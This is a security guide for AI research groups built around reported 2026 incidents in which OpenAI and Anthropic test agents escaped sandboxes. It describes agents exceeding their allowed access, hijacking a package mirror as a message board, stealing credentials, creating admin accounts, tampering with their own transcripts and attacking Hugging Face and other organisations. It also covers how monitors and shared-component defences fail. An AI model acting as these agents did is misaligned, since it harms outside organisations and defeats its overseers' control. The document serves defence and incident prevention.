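A researcher can start a cloud machine in minutes and forget it within a week. Nobody is likely to put such a machine on a list of systems to maintain. In Xu and colleagues' scans, many Ollama addresses appeared only briefly, and owners rarely upgraded outdated servers.

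When two organizations share a system, each can assume that the other has secured it. This kind of misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left a test range connected to the internet.

Research groups can also fail to make anyone responsible for acting on warnings. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents getting internet access against the rules. Responders came across the board again in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it when the company repaired the mirror in early July. OpenAI is now specifying which teams must take part in a response and who can decide to stop a run.

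However, owners don't always act. LiteLLM's staff knew their leaked master key needed to be revoked, but it stayed active for more than four months. Some of the companies that ignored Wiz's reports of leaked keys presumably also had people in charge of security. A machine's owner also needs the time and authority to fix it.

### Weaker safeguards for research than for production

OpenAI acknowledges that research workloads often lack the safeguards it uses for models available to customers. Its monitoring of models' written reasoning had also focused more on employees' use of coding agents than on research workloads. The people who designed these safeguards were probably thinking of customers, which training runs don't have.

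OpenAI considered research important enough to restrict access to unreleased weights carefully. Its planning concentrated on thieves who might want those weights, which was a different problem from an agent that left the weights alone and used the environment to attack somebody else.

Research groups also omit some safeguards for a good reason. A test of hacking ability is useless if a filter blocks the hacking. But a laboratory can remove the filter without relaxing its network rules, and a model without a filter needs stricter network rules. The UK AI Security Institute had switched off filters while allowing open internet access, and after it disclosed its incidents, Reuters described safeguards around agent testing as lax (Cai, in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches*).

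### The academic habit of sharing

Universities give accounts to students, visitors and outside collaborators, and researchers publish code so that others can check it. People used to working this way may see access restrictions as an obstacle to science. Publishing code can also expose any keys left in it.

There is little evidence that the culture of open science leaves systems exposed, and some evidence against it. Wiz found leaked keys at most of the leading private AI companies it analysed, even though those companies have strong commercial reasons for secrecy. A laboratory can also practise open science without exposing its machines, for example by publishing its code and data while keeping a login on its notebooks.

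Culture may matter more for how universities respond to a problem. An administrator who needs professors' consent for new network rules will probably introduce fewer than one who can impose them. Comparing the rates of open servers at universities and companies of similar size would be a better test of culture's effect than any of the incidents.

### When leaving a gap was reasonable

Tolerating these weaknesses was sometimes reasonable. For example, a student might train an image classifier on public photographs, using a rented machine with no credentials for anything else. An intruder could steal some computing time, but the student could delete the machine and restart from a checkpoint. A strict network rule that causes two days of debugging probably isn't worth it in that case.

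OpenAI similarly says that the controls in its own environment "balanced security and utility" given its understanding of the threat at the time, since some workloads needed packages or web pages. This is a fair defense of the original design, which already blocked direct internet access, but a weaker one of what happened after late May, when staff had seen agents get around the controls. OpenAI says that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

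The argument for leaving these gaps open is that the data has little value, recovery is easy, and controls take up research time. The first two claims are often false when the workload is an agent with tools.

An agent may use a machine without needing the data on it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face relayed their traffic through an unprotected application that may have held nothing valuable. A forgotten notebook of public photographs could relay traffic just as well.

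Recovery is easy only if the damage stays on machines that the group can erase. Restarting from a checkpoint doesn't repair another company's servers. Agents can also leave things behind that later agents find. On July 19, agents found the mirror's stolen signing key, which agents running a different model in a separate evaluation had left behind. By the next day, responders had to disable 311 repositories that agents had used as message boards and remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

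Groups also used to rely, often without saying so, on the low chance that anyone would find a particular weakness. An agent already inside the network can try everything it can reach. In the earlier example, if the chance of a break-in rises from 1% to 5%, the group's own expected loss rises from one hour to five, and the two-hour precaution is worth taking even if the group ignores everyone else's losses.

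Security controls take up research time, and that is still a valid reason to leave gaps open for workloads that aren't agents, because a classifier can't try to escape its environment. But the same cluster may run an agent next month under rules that someone chose for classifiers.

### Pressure from European regulators

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of the most powerful models, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. It began by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to MLex (2026). One topic of the requests was whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

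OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily provided documents about their incidents. Constantin cites a Euronews report that the European Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

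#### The research exemption

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. The break-ins happened during tests, and OpenAI never intended to release the model responsible for most of its incident. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, which makes it hard to apply to something that isn't yet a product.

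The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". The agents reached real systems, but the phrase may refer only to tests planned that way. If so, the Act would apply to a laboratory that planned a supervised test on real systems, but not to a less careful one whose sandbox failed by accident.

The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this doesn't give companies legal certainty. The Commission also argues that developers must assess and reduce an advanced model's risks from the start of its main training run until its retirement. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could therefore count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Andrš likewise warns companies not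 to assume that a model is out of scope because they keep it in-house (*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, 2026).

Another exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models developed and put into service only for scientific research. But other AI systems remain under the Act even when people use them for research, according to Recital 25, an explanatory passage available in the AI Act Explorer. Exempt work must still comply with the rest of EU law, so the exemption doesn't permit a laboratory to break into other people's computers.

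#### What the pressure can change

Published accounts differ on the Commission's strongest power. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the AI Office can't keep a model off the European market and can ultimately only impose fines. Soares reports that it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawal or recall would mean little for a model the developer never released. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could require limits on internet access until a developer fixes its safety problems. Such limits would affect research environments much more directly.

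Regulators also need to hear about incidents. After OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the EU AI Act, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog" (The Next Web). Soares reports that OpenAI also failed to file a required report about a May incident in which its agents interacted with the software site RubyGems. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face break-in reportable but cautions that future incidents may not be.

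More cases have followed. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing credentials. The prospect of a large fine may well make companies like Google more careful, but it will have little effect on a university group that runs agents on someone else's model, because the Act's risk duties fall mainly on the model's developer.

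### Making the safe choice easier

Most groups will therefore have to change their own incentives or have a funder or computing center change them. The incidents and surveys provide no measure of how well the following remedies work, so the comparison is based on how closely each one fits the causes.

| Remedy | Cause it fits best | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure template that is also the fastest option | Unsafe defaults | Building and updating it | Researchers avoid it if it lacks something they need |
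| Security engineer in the research team | Lack of knowledge | A salary | Everyone leaves security to the engineer |
| Blameless review | Warnings that reach the wrong people | Staff time after each incident | Nobody carries out the recommendations |
| Condition on a grant or computing time | Costs that fall on others | Checking compliance | Groups fill in the form or move to a private account |

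A template is the best place to start. One command could give a researcher a notebook with a GPU, a login, a private address, an owner's name and an expiry date. If that takes two minutes and setting up a machine by hand takes twenty, most people will choose the template without being required to. Suppose a laboratory starts 520 notebooks a year. Reviewing each one for half an hour would take 260 hours, while building a template in a week and maintaining it for a day a month would take about 136. A mistake in the template would affect every notebook, though, so it needs more careful testing than any single machine.

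Security engineers are more useful where projects differ too much for a template. OpenAI says that accidental gaps often appear when somebody changes a system without knowing how that affects security. An engineer who attends the team's planning meetings can catch such a change before anyone makes it. Similarly, respondents to the survey by Ben Amor and colleagues blamed lack of knowledge and poor code review more often than deadlines. A small university group can't afford its own engineer, but ten groups could share one.

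In a blameless review, the people involved explain what they knew and why their decision made sense to them, without fear of punishment. A review of OpenAI's June 27 decision could ask what the on-call staff knew about the message board and whether the team that had seen it in May could have told them. Punishing the person on call would answer neither question and encourage the next person to keep quiet. The threat of fines may make such reviews harder, because a company's lawyers will worry about what employees write down. Agreeing on the format before an incident could reduce this problem.

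Conditions on funding are the most direct way to hold a group responsible for a risk it creates for others. But a funder usually checks paperwork once a year, and hundreds of machines are created and deleted between checks. A computing center can do better because its scheduler can refuse any job that lacks a named owner or an approved network setting. The center also has to provide a template and some help with meeting the requirements. If it only adds requirements, a researcher with a deadline may use a credit card to rent a machine elsewhere. The center would have no control over that machine's network and might not know the machine exists.

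## Deciding which controls to put in place first

A research group can't introduce every control at once, and researchers may move their work to private machines if they face too many new rules in one month. The following method sets the order in which to introduce the controls.

1. Choose one kind of intruder and write down each step between their starting point and the harm.
2. For each control, mark the steps it would stop, slow or only reveal.
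3. Estimate what the control costs researchers in hours, including setup, broken jobs and waiting for approvals.
4. Start with the control that does the most per hour. Then rank the rest again, because a step that is already blocked needs less attention.

An opportunist has to find an open notebook, run a command on it, collect credentials, use them on other machines or accounts, and then fetch mining software or send data out. An agent already has a shell, but it still has to reach a shared service such as a package mirror, misuse it to act outside its sandbox, connect to the internet, collect credentials, and use them to gain further access inside the laboratory or at another organization.

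This invented example is for a 20-person laboratory. A control gets two points for each step it normally stops and one for each step it slows or reveals. The hours cover the first year. Several controls take fewer hours against agents because they only have to cover the agents' workloads and the services those workloads can reach.

| Control | Opportunist: points | Hours | Order | Agent: points | Hours | Order |
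|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed services (no public access without a login) | 4 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 6 |
| Scoped, short-lived keys | 2 | 40 | 2 | 2 | 40 | 2 |
| Live monitoring | 2 | 100 | 3 | 3 | 75 | 3 |
| Virtual-machine sandboxes | 1 | 100 | 4 | 1 | 30 | 4 |
| Default-deny egress, including for shared services | 1 | 150 | 5 | 3 | 40 | 1 |
| Separate clusters | 1 | 200 | 6 | 2 | 100 | 5 |

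Closing public services drops from first place to last because the agent is already inside. Default-deny egress rises from fifth to first because it blocks the agent's connection to the internet and protects other organizations from the agent. It does little against an opportunist, who can collect stolen keys in the server's replies.

Most groups face both intruders. These groups can start by closing their public services and restricting the agents' outbound network traffic, which takes 60 hours of work in total, and then move on to keys.

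The points are rough judgments, so a group should change them and see whether the order holds. For example, if the laboratory blocks the sandbox's direct connection but lets the package mirror contact any site, default-deny egress only slows the agent, so it gets one point instead of three and falls to fourth place. The OpenAI agents exploited an arrangement like this.

### Would these controls have changed the 2026 incidents?

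The table applies the same test to the OpenAI break-in and the three Anthropic incidents. The entries are inferences from the companies' accounts, except for OpenAI's own estimate for monitoring.

| Control | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Closed services | **Slowed.** A login on the application at Modal would have removed one relay, but the agents had others | **Probably stopped** some break-ins, if the victims had used strong passwords and required logins |
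| Scoped keys | **Slowed.** Narrower keys at Hugging Face would have limited the spread between clusters | **Slowed** one incident, in which a security scanner held usable credentials |
| Default-deny egress | **Probably stopped** the July escape, if the rule had also covered the package mirror | **Stopped** all three |
| Virtual-machine sandboxes | **Little effect** on the break-in, because agents could use the mirror from inside a sandbox | **No effect**, because the models didn't need to break out |
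| Separate clusters | **Slowed**, if each run had also had its own mirror | **No effect**, because the tests already ran on separate infrastructure |
| Live monitoring | **Revealed** more than a day before the break-in, by OpenAI's estimate | **Revealed**, and stopped if the monitor could block actions |

Default-deny egress does best in both columns, but the OpenAI entry depends on what the mirror could contact. Groups often mirror models as well as packages. If OpenAI's rule had allowed the mirror to contact Hugging Face, the agents might still have had a route to their target. The rule would also have needed to limit request types, so that the mirror could download named files but not upload anything.

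Scoped keys would have mattered more in the June takeover of the mirror than in July, after OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new workloads. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents set up their new message board by creating folders in the mirror without logging in. Refusing anonymous requests might have delayed them, though they had already found several flaws in the mirror software.

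A separate package mirror for each run would have left the agents without a shared message board. METR explains that the mirror didn't hide one user's package downloads from another, so agents could see signs of others working in parallel before any of them had posted a message. Without the board, each agent would have had to find the leaked tokens and the flaws in Hugging Face on its own. Some might have succeeded, but probably more slowly.

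The agent that broke out of the sandbox on July 9 still couldn't connect directly to the internet, so the sandbox's isolation mattered less than it might seem. Running the mirror inside a virtual machine would have been more useful against the agents that took over the mirror's host machine on July 19.

OpenAI's estimate for monitoring comes from a test that was easier than a new kind of attack would be, because the company had improved its monitor after the incident using what it had learned about the agents' behavior. Monitoring also depends on staff responding to alerts, and OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after receiving one on June 27.

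Anthropic had more time to notice its incidents. The earliest happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office. Even a weekly search of network logs for outside connections would probably have found it much sooner.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI began with emergency measures. On July 20, it blocked all outbound access from its research sandboxes, deleted their private links to the web cache and required every sandbox to run in a small virtual machine. It then removed the package mirror from that environment.

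The longer-term design that OpenAI described in August has four main parts:

- **Approved destinations only.** Research clusters can contact a short list of outside addresses. High-risk workloads get no internet access, direct or through another service, except to a store of saved pages where a task needs one. Other workloads need case-by-case approval to fetch live pages.
- **Virtual-machine sandboxes.** High-risk or untrusted code written by a model has to run in a virtual machine that limits its access to the host.
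- **Two independent network layers.** The sandbox restricts where traffic can go, and the cluster's infrastructure applies its own restrictions.
- **Safer supporting services.** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing any service that the sandboxes can still reach.

The last of these addresses the route the agents used. Jason Keirstead, technology chief at the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the sandboxed agents didn't need a caching proxy. OpenAI answers that some workloads need packages or web pages. But for a test with a fixed set of tools, a group can install the packages before the run and then remove the connection.

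To make these repairs, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff from other work to security and safety. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold and some research workloads were resuming slowly. OpenAI was also still building parts of the new design, so the description of it is partly a plan.

Anthropic's problem was different, since the test range had an open connection that nobody had checked. Anthropic admitted on August 31 that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It announced these changes for cybersecurity tests:

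- A classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious, now watches for attempts to probe or escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
- High-risk internal sandboxes have moved to stronger isolation.
- Outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards have to commit to a set of practices. These include a sealed sandbox, live monitoring and a prompt that lists which targets and actions are in scope.
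- Testers should also confirm that a task has a solution.

Anthropic also searched transcripts of its recent internal tests. It found that models had used configuration mistakes in some sandboxes, but none led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

The same announcement lists wider security work, most of which Anthropic did before it found the July incidents. The company had reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to weights or customer data, required internal services to verify each other's identity, and retired some shared services. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. None of this covered the outside test range where the models got onto the internet, which is a good reason to include contractors' systems when listing the steps an intruder might take.

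### Why layers need to be independent

Both companies are adding layers so that an agent has to get through several controls. Suppose each of three layers fails in 5% of evaluations. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.0125% of evaluations (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125).

Now suppose all three layers depend on one component, such as an administrator account that can change their settings. If that component fails in 2% of evaluations and takes every layer with it, the total becomes:

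2% + (98% × 0.0125%) ≈ 2.01%

The shared component makes a complete failure about 160 times as likely. If each evaluation is a separate draw, the chance of at least one complete failure over 100 evaluations is about 1.2% with independent layers and 87% with the shared component.

Adding a fourth layer that depends on the same account leaves the total at about 2%, while halving the account's failure rate cuts the total to about 1%. A group with several layers may therefore gain more from finding what those layers all depend on than from adding another.

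OpenAI's package mirror was such a component, because a flaw in it bypassed both the separate sandboxes and the block on internet access.

A group can look for shared components by asking, for each pair of layers, whether one stolen credential, one software flaw or one person's mistake would disable both. OpenAI's two network layers would be much less independent if the same configuration file controlled them. Two firewalls from the same maker may have the same flaw. A live monitor isn't independent of the sandbox if it relies on records that an agent can edit. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its own monitors use, so its monitoring seems to have been independent in this respect.

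The 5% figure also oversimplifies the risk from a capable agent. A forgotten firewall rule might be present in one evaluation in twenty by chance, but an agent searches for gaps and can use any gap it finds every time. If it can tell other agents, use of a rare flaw quickly becomes common. The calculation is useful for comparing designs, but a group shouldn't quote its result as the actual chance of an escape.

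### Containment or better-behaved models?

People who studied the incidents disagree about how much effort should go into walls around a model and how much into the model itself.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the break-in, told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look hard for holes if they are still motivated to cheat. Cotra wants laboratories and governments to develop common minimum standards so that models no longer have that motivation.

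Others see a familiar security failure. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the escape a classic failure of containment and recommends isolation, least privilege and short-lived credentials. It cites an earlier gap in ChatGPT's code sandbox, which blocked web requests but allowed DNS lookups. Researchers at the security company Check Point used those lookups to send data out and commands in, and OpenAI fixed the gap in February 2026. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that security researchers found the attack noisy and its techniques old.

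In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier takes a third position, that attempts at control are futile and policy should turn to defense. A research group could agree and still contain its own agents, since it is responsible for what they do. His argument gives even a group that runs no agents a reason to close public services and replace leaked keys, because other people's agents may attack it.

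#### The evidence for changing the model

OpenAI's view has moved towards Cotra's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

Anthropic has tested how training can produce such conduct. It deliberately trained a Claude model on 80 real training environments in which a model could cheat. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other organizations. The same model before this training didn't behave nearly as badly, nor did several of Anthropic's public models. This comparison makes the test stronger evidence than OpenAI's training records, although another model simulated all the systems under attack.

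Fixing such environments is a large job. In a review this spring, Anthropic flagged over 10% of those in use and found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Instructions take much less work to put in place. In some of OpenAI's tests, the customer setup, which included instructions, cut attacks on outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. It now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access. If somebody has left the connection open, the model can still obey the instruction, but telling it that it has no access would be false and may convince it that real systems are part of the simulation.

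#### Why a hundredfold reduction isn't enough

The hundredfold figure comes from a single evaluation and isn't an average. Even if it held everywhere, large numbers of agents could offset the benefit. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A hundredfold reduction would leave seven, and one agent was enough to find the 14 leaked tokens and post them for the rest. But seven agents might never have formed a group, so the damage could have fallen by more than a hundredfold.

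Agents can also stop following their instructions during a run. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't authorize that. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. A web page with hidden instructions could have a similar effect. A network rule applies whether or not the agent keeps following its instructions.

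A laboratory also cannot rely on testing to determine when a model is safe to run without containment. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

Cotra objects only to relying on containment by itself. A company that trains models should probably put much more effort into removing rewards for cheating, because its sandboxes will have to contain stronger agents every few months. A group that uses somebody else's model can't change the training, so it should put most of its effort into containment. It should also write clear instructions, since it can do that in an hour.

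### RAND's security levels

A group also needs to decide how strong its controls should be. In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organization RAND defined five security levels for protecting model weights. They identified 38 ways to attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-authored the RAND work.

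| Level | Attackers it should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking organizations |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

The 2024 report is the final version of an interim report that Nevo and colleagues published in 2023. Two newer documents build on its levels. Thiergart and colleagues published the first revision of their separate SL5 standard in May 2026, emphasizing measures that take years to prepare. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) adapts RAND's approach to protect training methods and other know-how. It defines five matching levels and 44 ways to attack, including overhearing a conversation or seeing a screen.

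RAND's security levels describe how well a laboratory can protect its model weights from theft. They are a poor guide to containing agents, because an agent can attack another organization without touching any weights. A university group with nothing worth stealing might reasonably choose SL1 for its models and still need a sealed sandbox for its agents.

### Three starting plans

The levels and timetables in these plans are judgments based on the ranking and the incidents, not recommendations from RAND.

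#### A university group

Suppose a group of 15 people uses public models, stores confidential interview transcripts, and has one part-time administrator. It should aim for SL2 for the transcripts and SL1 for everything else.

1. On the first day, scan for open notebooks and trackers, close them, and replace every key they could read.
2. In the first two weeks, set up a notebook template with a login and a private address. Give each project its own key, limited to its own folder, with a spending cap.
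3. Before running an agent, build a virtual machine with the necessary packages already installed. Allow it to contact only the model's API, and keep the API key outside it. Use ten sample transcripts instead of the full set, and state in the prompt what the agent may and may not do.
4. Over the next two months, introduce default-deny egress, starting with the projects that use transcripts.

The group can leave out a separate cluster and round-the-clock monitoring. Hacking tests on models with their safety filters turned off need much stronger precautions than the rest of its work, so the group shouldn't run them unless a computing center or specialist partner can isolate and monitor the runs.

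#### A start-up

The most important asset of a start-up with 40 staff may be the weights of its own model. The start-up should meet SL2 soon and work towards SL3 as the model becomes more valuable.

It can take the university group's first three steps in its first month, then move the weights to a separate cloud account. Training jobs should get short-lived credentials for that account, and anyone who wants to download weights should need a colleague's approval. The approval requirement also makes theft by an employee harder, which is part of the difference between SL2 and SL3.

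Next, it should send all research traffic through a proxy and limit its package mirror to named registries. Agents should have their own mirror and run on machines that hold no weights. By the end of the third month, somebody should be on call for alerts about unusual transfers and blocked connections.

The start-up also has training methods to protect. At their third level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for formally classifying know-how, separating groups of staff, adding insider controls, segmenting networks and checking suppliers. A company of 40 can begin by keeping its most valuable training recipe in a repository that only the people who use it can open. Fully separating staff would probably slow the company down too much, since the same few engineers work on everything.

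#### A frontier laboratory

*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the security of the leading AI companies as roughly equivalent to SL3, which isn't designed to stop the most capable states. These companies need separate schedules for containing AI agents, which is urgent, and protecting against states, which takes years.

Within weeks, a frontier laboratory should cut every route from its agents' sandboxes to the internet, including those through shared services. It should give each evaluation its own supporting services, add a second network layer controlled by a different team, and run a monitor that can block an action. It should apply the same rules to contractors and to models it never intends to release, since an internal research model drove most of the OpenAI break-in. The laboratory should postpone hacking tests of its strongest models until these controls are working.

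At the same time, the organization should begin the slow work for SL4 and SL5. Some of it, such as constructing facilities and buying hardware, has to be planned years ahead, according to Thiergart and colleagues. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes SL5 as covering physical security, insiders and suppliers as well as computers, and acknowledges that it is difficult to achieve while staying productive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that protecting know-how at the top two levels could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on remote work and travel, some of which could need government help.

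A laboratory can reduce that cost by applying the highest level of security to a small part of its work. It could keep the weights of its strongest model in an isolated facility while most researchers use smaller models on an ordinary cluster. This works only if the smaller models can't break into the facility, so the facility and the cluster need separate networks, administrators and package services.

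## Testing the controls, noticing a breach and stopping a run

A group can install all the controls in these plans and still not know whether they work. Anthropic and Irregular believed their test range had no internet access. Anthropic now says checking every internet route before the tests would have helped reveal the open connection sooner.

A written rule may not be enforced. An administrator may never have applied it to a new cluster, or a later change to another system may have undone it. A recent, failed attempt to break the rule from where an intruder would start is better evidence that it is enforced.

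### Four tests from inside a workload

The tester needs written permission. They should tell one manager about the test but not the people who watch for alerts, so that the test also shows whether those people notice it. They should run the test as an ordinary job, with the same network settings and credentials as a researcher's job.

| Test | What to do | Expected result | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
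| Forbidden destination | Contact a test server that the group owns outside its network, first directly and then through each shared service | Nothing arrives at the test server | Daily, and before every agent evaluation |
| Cloud credentials | Ask the metadata service for a credential, with and without a session token | No credential if the job needs none; otherwise a short-lived one for that job's own role, and only with the session token | Weekly, and after any change to machine images |
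| Another team's storage | Try to read and overwrite a test file that another team has put in its own bucket | "Access denied" both times | Weekly, and after any change to permissions |
| Revoked key | Create a test key, use it, revoke it and keep trying it | Refusal within the provider's usual delay | Monthly, and after every real leak |

In the first test, the tester needs to check the outside server's own log, because a package mirror can send a request and still return an error to the job. An attacker can hide stolen data in that request. In the storage test, "not found" doesn't count as a pass, because the tester may have mistyped the file's name.

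A test can also pass because the job has no working network connection. Tests should therefore pair each forbidden action with a permitted one that should succeed, such as downloading an approved package. Every refusal should appear in the logs, and repeated refusals should alert somebody.

If a control breaks at a random time, a daily test finds the fault after 12 hours on average, and a quarterly test finds it after more than six weeks. A script can run the first three tests in a few minutes, so there is little reason to wait for an annual audit.

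These tests can't find every route. According to OpenAI, three attempts on July 6 to reach outside addresses through its rebuilt package mirror failed with an error. A tester who sent the same requests would have marked the control as working, but agents got through about 35 hours later. Blocking one method may also lead an intruder to try another. According to Elastic, which sells security software, a list of approved addresses at Hugging Face stopped the agents' early attempts to reach the metadata service. The agents read credentials from local files instead.

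OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to check regularly for such weaknesses. These tools should find more than a fixed script does, but a model that searches for ways to escape needs at least as much containment as any other agent.

### How the 2026 breaches came to light

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and found forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response still didn't know about the board in early July |
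| June 27 | An alert reported a sweep of network ports at OpenAI | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | The package mirror crashed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator rights | OpenAI took the mirror offline and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | OpenAI reports no new alert | It resumed cybersecurity evaluations |
| By July 13 | Hugging Face's own monitoring revealed the intrusion | Hugging Face locked the agents out and disclosed the attack on July 16 |
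| July 17 | OpenAI had learned of the disclosure | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| July 19 | An alert reported unusual activity by the mirror's cloud accounts | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation that afternoon |
| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved | It contacted Hugging Face and discovered the connection |
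| July 23–24 | Anthropic searched its past test runs | It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day and identified its three incidents on the second |

OpenAI discovered the connection partly by luck. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's mirror.

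Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because it didn't alert the researchers running the evaluation. That seems right for the days of the attack, when OpenAI reports no alert. But the June 27 alert worked, since responders traced it to the right evaluation, and the mistake that day was letting the run continue.

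OpenAI's alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on weekends. The attack on Hugging Face also spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI doesn't say whether weekend staffing affected its response, but a group that runs agents overnight or on weekends needs someone who can respond at those times.

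Hugging Face found the intrusion by using a language model to sort security alerts and connect related ones. Anthropic found its incidents only by searching old records. The two affected organizations it reached hadn't noticed the incidents, so waiting for a complaint would not have revealed them.

### Why the warnings didn't stop the runs

By July 5, people at OpenAI had seen agents exchange messages through the mirror, get onto the internet, scan the internal network and take administrator rights. No single person seems to have known all of this.

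A shared incident record for each important system could prevent this. Anyone who saw something odd about the mirror would add it to the mirror's record, and the next responder would read the record before deciding what to do.

In its account, OpenAI also doesn't identify who could have ordered a stop on June 27 or who approved the restart on July 7. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticizes the company's report for lacking self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

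Under OpenAI's new rule for the most serious alerts, the teams on call are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On July 19, this would have led to a pause about two hours before agents read the 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud store. The company instead began stopping runs five and a half hours after the alert.

Anthropic admits that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. Reading a few transcripts at random would hardly have helped, because only six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in. Someone who read 100 transcripts would have had about a 0.4% chance of seeing one. Searching the network logs for outside addresses would have been much quicker. Some misconduct doesn't show up in those logs, so a program also needs to screen every transcript and pass suspicious ones to a person. OpenAI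 aims to do this for every workload in which a model can use tools.

### A minimum for detection and response

A small group can set up most of the following with its cloud provider's standard tools.

1. **Central logs that workloads can't alter.** Send each entry immediately to a separate account, where workloads can add records but not change or delete them. Agents in the OpenAI incident tampered with some of their own transcripts. Keep the monitoring system's keys out of the research environment too, since the 956 secrets included credentials for OpenAI's monitoring sensors. An alert should also go out when a machine stops sending logs.

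2. **Alerts on new outbound destinations and new administrator accounts.** On June 26, agents created two administrator accounts on OpenAI's mirror within ten minutes. Responders discovered the takeover nine days later. Elastic also recommends watching for programs that read credential files, stolen credentials in use and new containers with special privileges. It advises keeping these alerts on even for approved agents. Alerts on new destinations are easiest to manage under default-deny, because an open network produces too many of them.

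3. **Decoy credentials.** Put a key that opens nothing where an intruder would look, such as a project folder or the secrets store. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so any attempt deserves an immediate response. Use a different decoy in each place to show where the intruder found it. An intruder may copy a decoy without trying it, so the secrets store should also raise an alert when somebody reads one.

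4. **A tested stop switch.** It should stop the chosen workloads, prevent the scheduler from restarting them, cut their network access and revoke their credentials. Killing the programs alone leaves any stolen keys working. The switch also needs a current list of where each model is running. OpenAI had reported all workloads using the research model's family shut down by July 23, but found another version still running and shut it down on July 29. Test the switch every three months on harmless jobs, and measure the time until the last one stops.

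5. **A named decision-maker.** At any hour, one person and a deputy should have the authority to stop a run without asking the researcher who owns it. In a small group, the rule can be that whoever sees the alert stops the run if neither answers within 30 minutes. At $3 per GPU-hour, pausing a job on 100 GPUs for two hours wastes $600, which is a reasonable price for a false alarm. Someone other than the run's owner should approve the restart.

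6. **A rebuild plan.** It should list clean machine images, the credentials to replace, the people to notify and the order of work. Save copies of the affected disks and logs before erasing anything. OpenAI had a new mirror running less than five and a half hours after it opened an incident on July 5, but that speed was little use while another route remained open. Before restarting, repeat the four tests and check that someone has explained how the intruder got in.

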